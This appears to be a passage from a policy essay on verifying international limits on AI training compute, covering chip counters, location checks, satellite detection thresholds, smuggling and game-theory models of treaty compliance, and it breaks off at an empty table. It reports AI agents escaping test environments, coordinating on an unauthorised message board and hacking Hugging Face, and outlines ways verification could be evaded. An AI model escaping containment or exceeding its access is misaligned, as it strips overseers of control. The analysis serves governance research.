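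Small differences between machines complicate this check. AI chips split a calculation into many parallel, low-precision steps, and the same job can give slightly different results on different equipment. A cheat could blame a mismatch on this noise. For models already in use, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces the noise mostly to settings that stay fixed, such as the hardware and the software version. An inspector who copied those settings could reasonably demand a much closer match.

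Model evaluations are the weakest equivalent of nuclear inspections. A laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and rival governments will accept the number, but they have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. An inspector could confirm that a company ran a particular test on a particular model and reported the true score. But the test might miss a dangerous ability, especially as some models can detect when they are being tested. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification treats certifying evaluations as one of three goals, alongside tracking chips and checking that those chips are not being used for large-scale training.

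### Krawec's comparison of 24 nuclear tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Christina Krawec asks which of the IAEA's tools would be useful for AI, whether or not the world needs an equivalent agency. Krawec lists 24 tools, grouped by whether the information comes from the state, the agency's own inspections or elsewhere. For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent in model development and in computing power, then considers how complex it would be, whether several countries would have to take part, who would want it and how soon it could start.

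Krawec discusses three tools in detail and rates their feasibility high, medium and low.

A copy of the IAEA's database of public information gets the high rating. The original automatically collects news, government documents, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting it. A version for AI could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. A university or charity could build one without permission from any government or company.

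Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States sometimes send the IAEA trade data that they do not have to disclose, and AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The companies could also report incidents, the results of attempts to make a model misbehave, and outside audits. Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation might persuade them to do so.

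Inventories receive the low rating. A nuclear site must list all its material for the IAEA, and a data centre could list its chips, servers, memory and cooling equipment in the same way. Krawec sees no conceptual problem with this, but no international body has the power to demand the lists.

Feasibility in this ranking therefore depends largely on consent. A list of chips is technically simple, since any competent data centre already has one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the American government collects such lists from some foreign data centres, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year in return for easier access to chips. The database is easy to build because nobody has to agree to it, but that also means it would contain little that a developer wanted to hide.

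Other nuclear inspection tools would not work for AI for physical reasons. The IAEA can detect traces of uranium on a cloth wiped across a surface, sometimes long after the work has stopped. Training a model leaves no such residue, so once the chips have cooled and someone has deleted the logs, an inspector would find only an ordinary data centre.

### Which hardware tools exist

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI, and sorted them by readiness. Some tools fall into more than one category because their simple versions are closer to use than their secure ones.

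| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls, software that recognises AI training when the customer cooperates |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Secure operation counters on chips, cryptographic proof of training, remote off-switches |
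| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several governments have approved it |

Even the tools in the top row have gaps. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. No one has published figures on how often power monitoring would mistake a weather simulation for AI.

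A secure counter inside each chip would be the most useful tool for a rule based on training compute. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the owner could tamper with them. One proposed replacement would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Another would put a guard processor in a sealed case between the chip and the outside world. Ansari found that nobody had built either design or tested it against physical attack.

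Ansari argues that both designs should be held to the IAEA's standard, under which tampering should leave evidence but need not be impossible. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the lock on one chip, but defeating it on 100,000 without an inspector noticing would be much harder. Secretly altering the chips at the factory is the greater danger, because one change could affect a whole production run.

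Ansari cites an estimate that development would take between 18 months and four years. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, so a programme that began today would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough to impose such designs until between 2032 and 2036, so there is little time to spare.

Location checks have progressed faster. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds cannot be more than 750 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because networks are often slow. Researchers have tried a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for the newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million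 a year, a trivial amount for the industry. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips.

Cryptographic proofs could in theory show that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it, but for AI they still require a very large amount of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists less demanding substitutes and their drawbacks. A secure zone inside the chip is fast, but everybody has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which China is unlikely to do when the manufacturer is American. Replaying parts of a training run takes little computation but gives only statistical confidence that the run followed the rules.

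### A worked example

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^27 operations, about twice the size of Grok 4's, and a developer wants to do one secretly in 100 days. An H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is some 40% of its maximum. One hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations:

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290,000 chips

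At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they need about 400 MW.

Newer chips reduce both numbers. A Blackwell chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, of which about 10^15 are useful, and needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. The same run would take about 116,000 of these chips and 230 MW.

| Size of run | H100 chips | Power | Blackwell chips | Power |
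|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW | 116,000 | 230 MW |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 29,000 | 40 MW | 11,600 | 23 MW |
| 10^25 (the EU's threshold) | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1,160 | 2.3 MW |
| 10^24 (MIRI's proposed ban) | 290 | 0.4 MW | 116 | 0.2 MW |

A training run of 10^27 operations would be hard to hide because it would draw 400 MW, as much electricity as some 330,000 American homes use. The site would need its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, because their rows of cooling towers would look odd on any other building of that size. The H100s alone would also cost about $9 billion at 2025 prices.

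The chips would be harder to track than the building. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which public sources link 15.7 million to an owner. They think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, more than three times as many as the run needs. They therefore do not rule out a secret site with 100,000 chips, although they think it would be hard to hide.

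A large company could more simply do the banned run in a publicly known data centre. Satellite images would show a busy building, just as they had before the run, so an agency would need meters, records or people inside to find out what the data centre was computing.

A run with a tenth of the compute, or 10^26 operations, would still use 23 to 40 MW if it took 100 days, and satellites would probably detect the site. If the developer took 300 days instead, the run would need fewer than 4,000 Blackwell chips and less than 8 MW. Satellites don't reliably detect sites that small, so the agency might miss it.

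Below that, physical detection soon fails. A site with about 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of cooling units that hospitals and supermarkets use, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. This is why the MIRI draft, with its limit of 10^24 FLOP, relies on registering nearly every AI chip instead of searching for buildings.

The 10 MW threshold is uncertain because it rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

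### Objections to checking compute

Once a banned model exists, its owner can send it abroad in an afternoon, and no inspector can count the copies. An agency would therefore need to detect the training run before it ends. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a system which detects a run only after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". An agency that met the IAEA's one-month goal would discover a 100-day run with more than two months left, but governments would have to act quickly and have agreed beforehand on what to do. There is no good way to control a model that its developer has already published.

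Better methods also keep reducing the compute developers need. If the requirement falls by two-thirds a year, as the MIRI researchers assume, what takes 10^27 operations today will take 10^26 in about two years and 10^25 in about four. Even if nobody broke it, the treaty in the example would go from easy to very difficult to police within a few years.

Lowering the limit each year would keep the rule meaningful but make violations smaller and harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring those in known data centres should work at almost any limit, although the cost rises as more sites come under the rules. Only the search for hidden sites would fail as the limit falls. An agency that registered chips early would have fewer hidden ones to look for later, which is a strong reason to start a register before agreeing on a limit.

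The agency could not stop the research behind these gains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review large training runs for forbidden new methods, but only runs on monitored chips would be covered. A small group could still come up with new methods using a whiteboard and a few unregistered machines.

A limit on initial training would not cover the methods behind much recent progress, which developers apply after the main training run. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of problems and learns from the successful attempts. Another is letting a finished model "think" for longer before it answers, which uses more compute for each question.

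An agency could count all the operations in a data centre, whatever their purpose, or set a separate limit on further training, as the MIRI draft does. The first option would also restrict ordinary use by millions of customers. The second requires inspectors to distinguish reinforcement learning from customer service, which may become very hard because both consist largely of a model producing answers. Ansari found almost no research on how to govern the compute that models use when they answer questions. This seems to be the most serious technical gap, because a developer could exploit it without hiding anything.

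Inspections can expose secrets because, to check a limit, monitors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley notes that this could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. The problem gets worse as analysis improves, since a rival could store harmless-looking reports today and learn more from them in a few years with better AI systems.

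Supporters reply that equipment can filter what inspectors see. A meter could report only that a site had stayed below its limit, and the owner could check what the meter had recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the related problem of recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers when neither side trusts the other's electronics. Daley considers it unproven that any filter would withstand a determined state. Still, the superpowers once let each other's inspectors live outside their missile factories, so a government must be able to tolerate some exposure if it wants the agreement enough.

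Finally, people smuggle chips. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send restricted chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that they set up non-working replicas of the missing servers for an inspection. Similar replicas could fool an inspector who only reads serial numbers.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching machines on during visits and combining several kinds of check. They suggest randomly asking owners to send particular chips to an American embassy within a day or two. If one chip in a hundred had disappeared, a request for 300 chips would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. These requests would make large-scale smuggling risky for the owner, though they would not recover the lost chips. They think officials could introduce checks like these in about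 a year, but the American export control agency has too little money and staff to carry them all out alone.

### What an agency could check, and when

| Rule | Could an agency check it? | Main method or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every data centre above about 10 MW | Now | Satellites, electricity records, visits |
| Report how many AI chips each declared site has | Now | Counting, and switching on a random sample |
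| Run an agreed safety test before release | Now, if inspectors can attend | The developer might still test a different version |
| Keep chips in the declared country | After a year or so | Location checks, random returns |
| Keep training at declared sites below a limit | After several years of development | Secure counters, or re-running parts of the work |
| Do no large training at secret sites | Partly, and less each year | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
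| Do no research on more efficient training | No | Ideas need little equipment |
| Delete every copy of a model | No | Copies leave no trace |
| Build no model with a dangerous ability | No | Nobody can reliably measure it |

The list covers data centres only. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules on mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons.

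Inspectors could do some of the work that immature technology cannot. If governments were willing, they could be stationed permanently at the largest data centres to watch the meters and cut the power when a company refused to explain a job. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort at any supervised site. It would be crude and expensive, but it would not require a new generation of chips.

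### Is verification the real obstacle?

Governments would struggle to verify whether other countries were complying with limits on AI training. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he wondered whether China would pause too. No current method could reliably show whether China was continuing at small secret sites. Determining what a large known site was computing would require China to let inspectors in.

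However, doubts about verification do not explain why states have avoided rules that an agency could already check. For example, no international agreement requires governments to declare their large data centres, although most are visible from space.

In the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year on its territory to verify compliance, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from science. When the two sides could not agree, they banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground ones.

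If verification were the main cause of the stall in AI, we would expect agreements on the rules that are easy to verify and arguments about the hard ones. Instead, negotiations have not begun on either. Technical doubts about verification would probably delay a strict cap between the United States and China even if both wanted one. But governments that cite such doubts about declarations, chip counts and witnessed tests are mostly reluctant for other reasons.

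## Why the leading states withhold consent

Governments withhold consent even from rules that an agency could already check, so at least part of the explanation is political. Most people point to rivalry between the United States and China. Other possible explanations are the American government's dislike of international authority, the influence of AI companies, developing countries' wish for access to AI, disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and the UN's slowness and lack of money.

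The second half of 2026 is a good test of these explanations, because governments had unusually strong reasons to act. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident in a special brief in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that current safeguards were "unravelling". Two days after that warning, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

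### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France held the presidency of the Security Council that month and called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI for 23 September. The Council had debated AI in 2023 and 2025, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. That argument matters legally because the Council can issue binding orders once it finds a threat to the peace.

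Four guests briefed the ministers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what they asked for:

- Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for the licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
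- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests, and a system through which states could assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.
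- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents had done. He warned against fear-based accounts of AI and favoured more open-source development.

Only Bengio asked for a power to refuse permission. Amodei's verification system would need somebody to run the checks, but in the published accounts of his speech he did not propose an agency.

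Those accounts mention no Chinese company. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported on the day of the meeting that two Chinese developers were expected to speak, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report names only the four guests above.

The same report covers all five permanent members. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) adds more from the American, British and French speeches.

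| State | What its representative told the Council | Attitude to an international regulator |
|---|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI | In favour, without details |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure safety and transparency; the G20 should seek a single set of global standards | In favour of common rules; no new body proposed |
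| China | Countries should cooperate and give development and security equal weight | Not opposed in principle |
| Russia | States should decide on controls at national level; any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus | Opposed in effect |
| United States | Worries about control are no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures | Opposed |

Russia's position is closer to the American one than its wording suggests, because if each state decides on its own controls and international talks require consensus, no government has to accept a rule it dislikes. Russia has little frontier AI industry to protect, but its forces use AI in Ukraine, and it has also resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons.

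France would therefore probably have faced two vetoes if it had proposed a regulator, but it did not, and the meeting was only a briefing. When the Council discussed new technology again on 24 November, Guterres repeated his request for a framework with independent oversight. He added that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

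### How the American position changed

In March 2024 the United States was leading the UN's work on AI, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors of the US-led General Assembly resolution. But the resolution placed no duties on anyone, so even then the United States was not offering to let international officials supervise American companies.

Eighteen months later, under President Trump, the US government opposed even much milder cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In February 2026, the United States voted against the scientific panel's members.

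Trump's statements in autumn 2026 varied in tone. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he specifically opposed global rules.

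He seems to have moved a little on whether AI is dangerous, but hardly at all on international control.

American officials give two distinct reasons for withholding consent, the race with China and an objection to outside authority. A government worried only about the race should be interested in a scheme that restrained China equally, and should have no objection to a scientific panel, which restrains nobody. The Trump administration objected to the panel, and Kratsios told the Council in 2026 that even dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration's attitude extends beyond AI. It has left the World Health Organization, and in January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 other international organisations, including the IPCC.

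The timing also suggests that rivalry is only part of the explanation. The United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, well before it sponsored the UN resolution. The rivalry continued under the next administration, but the American position at the UN changed sharply. Rivalry can explain why neither administration offered to admit inspectors, but the change of president better explains why the United States also turned against assessment and dialogue.

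### What China supports

China has been friendlier to international oversight, at least in its speeches. At the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, it said AI must not become a "runaway horse" (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

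China has clear reasons to prefer the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council and support from many developing countries in the General Assembly, whereas rich democracies lead most of the alternatives. China also wants governments to be in charge, which suits a state that already controls its companies tightly. Despite supporting the UN, it also founded WAICO.

At home, Chinese officials have begun to write in stark terms about losing control of AI. The authorities released a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks, on 14 September 2026. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment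 called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

China also protects its technology. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, though not access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, though the government may also want an advantage over its rivals.

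China risks little by supporting oversight while the United States refuses, because nobody is going to ask China to deliver. It has not publicly offered to admit international inspectors to its data centres or to show a UN body its unreleased models. It also stayed out of the ministers' statement in Seoul and the Paris Declaration. The Qiushi essay is better evidence of real concern, because its main readers are Party officials, and a government that only wanted to embarrass Washington would have had little need to alarm them. The essay suggests that some people close to the leadership take the danger seriously, but it does not show what they would give up to reduce it.

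### What the two governments agreed with each other

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and made some progress on AI.

After the Washington meeting, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI planned for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

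Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 10 November that under the plan each side would alert the other directly to serious incidents, and that they expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

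Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a television interview he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, so it is unclear how much the agreement covers. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

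The United States and China kept competing even as their presidents met. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could test the improvement in relations.

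One would expect such agreements from rivals who fear an accident but do not want to slow down. A warning that a model has escaped could stop either side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, and neither side has to give up computing power to send one. The agreements also suggest that rivals can still cooperate in some areas. Washington has agreed to share incident reports and testing methods with its main competitor while rejecting new global structures for AI, so its objection must be partly to having a third party in charge.

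### A two-state example

A simple game shows why two governments might both refuse limits that would leave both better off. States A and B must each choose either to restrain their AI developers or to race. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each cell is A's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

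If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

Now add an agency that detects secret racing with probability *p*, early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats on an agreement gets 5 if the agency misses it and 2 if the agency catches it. On average it gets:

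5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 5 − 3*p*

Keeping the agreement gives 4, so it is at least as good as cheating when 4 ≥ 5 − 3*p*, or when *p* is at least 1/3. The agency can therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating.

That result depends heavily on how much a government values winning alone. If it believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, it might set that value at 10 instead of 5. The average return on cheating becomes 10 − 8*p*, and the agency has to catch at least three in four cheats. Talk of AI supremacy therefore makes any agreement harder to police, even if the technology and the inspectors stay the same.

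Better detection reduces how much states need to trust each other, but it does not remove the need, because a state that expects the other to cheat would still rather race than fall behind. If the agency catches half of all cheats, state A should restrain itself only if it thinks state B is at least 67% likely to do the same. If the agency catches 80%, that threshold falls to about 22%.

In the example so far, racing is safe for the country that does it. Suppose instead that each racing country adds a risk of catastrophe for both, which lowers each country's score by *d* points on average. If only one country races, it gets 5 − *d* and the other gets −*d*. If both race, each gets 2 − 2*d*.

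| What a state gets | No danger (*d* = 0) | Some danger (*d* = 1.5) | Great danger (*d* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| It restrains, the other races | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Best choice | Race | Do what the other does | Restrain |

If racing is somewhat dangerous, a state no longer wants to race when the other holds back, so an agreement could hold without inspectors as long as each side trusted the other. If racing is very dangerous, a state should hold back whatever the other does. Two governments with identical interests could therefore disagree completely about a treaty because one thinks the danger, *d*, is close to zero and the other thinks it is 3.

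The table assumes that a second racer makes the world more dangerous, and for real negotiations this may be the most important assumption in the example. A government may instead believe that one reckless developer anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, if B is going to race regardless, A faces the danger whether or not it races, and racing gives it a chance of the benefits. With *d* at 3, A would get −3 by restraining itself and 2 − 3 = −1 by racing. So a government can believe that AI might kill everybody and still race, if it is sure that its rival will.

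Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. In effect, he argued that restraint would leave the United States exposed to a danger that others would create anyway. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem. In an open letter, he urged the two countries to align their approaches so that competition between them did not cause "a race to the bottom" (Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026)).

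Unlike the two governments in the example, the United States and China are not equally advanced in AI. China has a reason to refuse a treaty that froze AI at its present level, because it would preserve the American lead. The United States has a reason to refuse a common ceiling somewhat above today's best models, because it would let China catch up. Terms that suit both are therefore harder to negotiate than a symmetrical game suggests.

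### Is the disagreement about the risk itself?

Governments disagree about the size of the danger. On the same day in September, Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)), while Kratsios treated worries about control as no reason to constrain development. Experts and executives disagree too. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could threaten all of humanity. Delangue, the head of a company that rogue agents had just hacked, thought the greatest danger was unequal power, with attackers outmatching defenders and a handful of firms and states dominating all the others.

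Disagreement about risk does not appear to be the main obstacle. Evidence of risk grew over a summer in which AI agents escaped, and some positions shifted afterwards. Washington agreed to an incident channel with Beijing, and six American companies accepted outside audits under the White House accord. But the United States continued to reject global governance.

Even if ministers agreed that AI is dangerous, they might not agree on a regulator, because they could fear different dangers. A minister who fears that a model will escape has a good reason to want inspections everywhere. One who mainly fears concentrated power may be wary of a strong global agency and prefer more open-source models, which no inspector could recall. Delangue's proposals are closer to the second view.

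### Are the companies to blame?

Stokel-Walker observes that frontier companies have often asked governments to move quickly on AI without slowing its development. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the scientific panel and the Dialogue, told him that companies calling for international action had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN's discussions.

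This criticism is a little harsh. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have people on an AI commission that the International Telecommunication Union launched in July 2026, and Altman and Amodei briefed the Council. But the commission's first meeting called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI, and endorsing that is much easier than helping to design an inspectorate.

Some in the industry have also spent heavily to keep regulation light at home. Leading the Future, an American campaign group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A company can oppose a national law that would apply to it before its competitors and still sincerely want global rules that cover them all.

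In September 2026 the leading companies made stronger public demands. Amodei called for a slower pace, with the backing of his main rivals. He also asked for third-party evaluation of models, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

On that day, at least, the American government was more opposed to global rules than the heads of the country's leading AI companies were, which makes it hard to argue that industry dictated the refusal. Industry has probably had more influence on what gets proposed. Executives have asked for standards, tests and incident reports, all of which would let their companies keep developing AI, and they seldom ask for a body that could order them to stop. Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, responded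 to the Council meeting by demanding licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself.

The companies are also in a version of the two-state game. Each could lose customers and investors by slowing down alone, so it has a legitimate reason to ask governments to impose the same rule on everyone. But a company that asks for such a rule loses nothing if governments never adopt it.

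### Developing countries and access

The Dialogue in Geneva showed that many governments at the UN care more about getting AI than about slowing it. Stokel-Walker notes that some countries gain more than others from fast development, and that governments often talk at cross purposes.

Kratsios appealed to this interest. After rejecting new global structures, he told the Council that the United States wanted its "allies and partners" to share in the benefits of the technology. China offers training and open models through WAICO. A poor country that receives such offers from both powers stands to gain by accepting them and has little reason to annoy either one by demanding inspections.

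These governments are also concerned about the risks. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022, and the UN's summary listed control and accountability alongside fair access. South Africa and Kenya signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. An agency that helped members with testing and also set limits on developers could appeal to governments with both concerns.

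Developing countries have no veto over Washington or Beijing, so their priorities cannot explain why the two governments have not accepted oversight. Those priorities explain only why the General Assembly has not put more pressure on the two governments.

### The UN's money and speed

The UN works slowly, and its panel depends on donors. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI, but that nobody had yet excluded it from them.

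A lack of money does little to explain why no international AI regulator exists. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, roughly the 2025 price of 15,000 H100 chips. The United States and China could easily pay for an AI agency of that size. The UN has little money for this work mostly because of its members' reluctance, since they chose to give the panel no budget of its own.

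The slowness of treaty negotiations better explains why the leading states withhold consent, because a treaty that takes five years may regulate a technology that no longer exists. But states that want to move faster can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for WAICO. Oweke notes that even inside the UN, members can introduce a resolution at any time without waiting for the scheduled review of the panel and the Dialogue.

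### What the public wants

Surveys give no sign that public opinion is stopping governments from agreeing to global rules. In early 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The United States, whose government is the most opposed to global rules, tied with Italy for the highest share of people who were more concerned, at 50%.

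The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and roughly three-quarters expected international laws to play a part.

Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. These figures are a problem for any plan in which the United States or China runs the agency.

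Neither survey shows how strongly people feel. Someone may tell an interviewer they favour international AI laws and still vote on prices or immigration. This kind of support allows governments to negotiate, but it doesn't lead voters to punish them if they fail to. People can also express support in a survey without having to give up a cheaper medicine or a better job in return for slower development.

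### Could smaller states go ahead without them?

The record suggests that the leading states withhold consent mainly because of the rivalry between the United States and China and the American objection to international authority. Rivalry explains the chip controls on both sides, Trump's insistence on staying ahead of China, and the narrow scope of what he and Xi agreed. The United States has also opposed bodies that would not restrain anyone, which its objection to international authority explains. Disagreement about the danger makes both problems worse, because a government that expects little harm from racing sees little reason to give up a lead or accept oversight. The companies, the developing countries and the UN's weaknesses seem to matter less.

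The explanations also differ in what they predict for other states.

| If the main obstacle is ... | Smaller states should ... |
|---|---|
| Rivalry between the two leading powers | Go ahead, since they are not in the race |
| American objection to international authority | Go ahead, outside any body the United States can block |
| Disagreement about the danger | Go ahead if they are worried |
| The UN's money and speed | Go ahead somewhere else |
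| Influence of frontier companies | Go ahead if they do not host one |
| Wish for access to AI | Hold back, even if the leading powers drop out |

Most of the explanations therefore imply that a group of worried smaller states would already have built an institution. These states have gone part of the way. The Center on International Cooperation sees coalitions of like-minded states as one of three levels of current AI diplomacy, alongside the deal between Washington and Beijing and the UN's own processes. But the Finnish and Norwegian call is only for governments to explore an institution, and the Paris Declaration is weaker still. No coalition has created even a small inspectorate among its own members, although neither the United States nor China could veto one.

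One reason is that such a body would have few frontier developers to inspect. Another is that these states depend on American chips and models, and many rely on the United States for their defence. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. A government that made access to its market conditional on international inspections would have to expect a similar threat, and it could also lose access to the best models. The wish for access probably restrains Norway and Canada too, though it is usually treated as a concern of poor countries.

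## Earlier international regulators: what made them possible

States have created international regulators for dangerous technologies, several of them during the Cold War, so rivalry between leading states cannot by itself explain why AI has no such regulator. But the earlier bodies often took decades to gain real powers, and some of those powers barely applied to the states most advanced in the technology.

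| Regime | Trigger | Benefit for joining | Time taken | Leading powers | Powers granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
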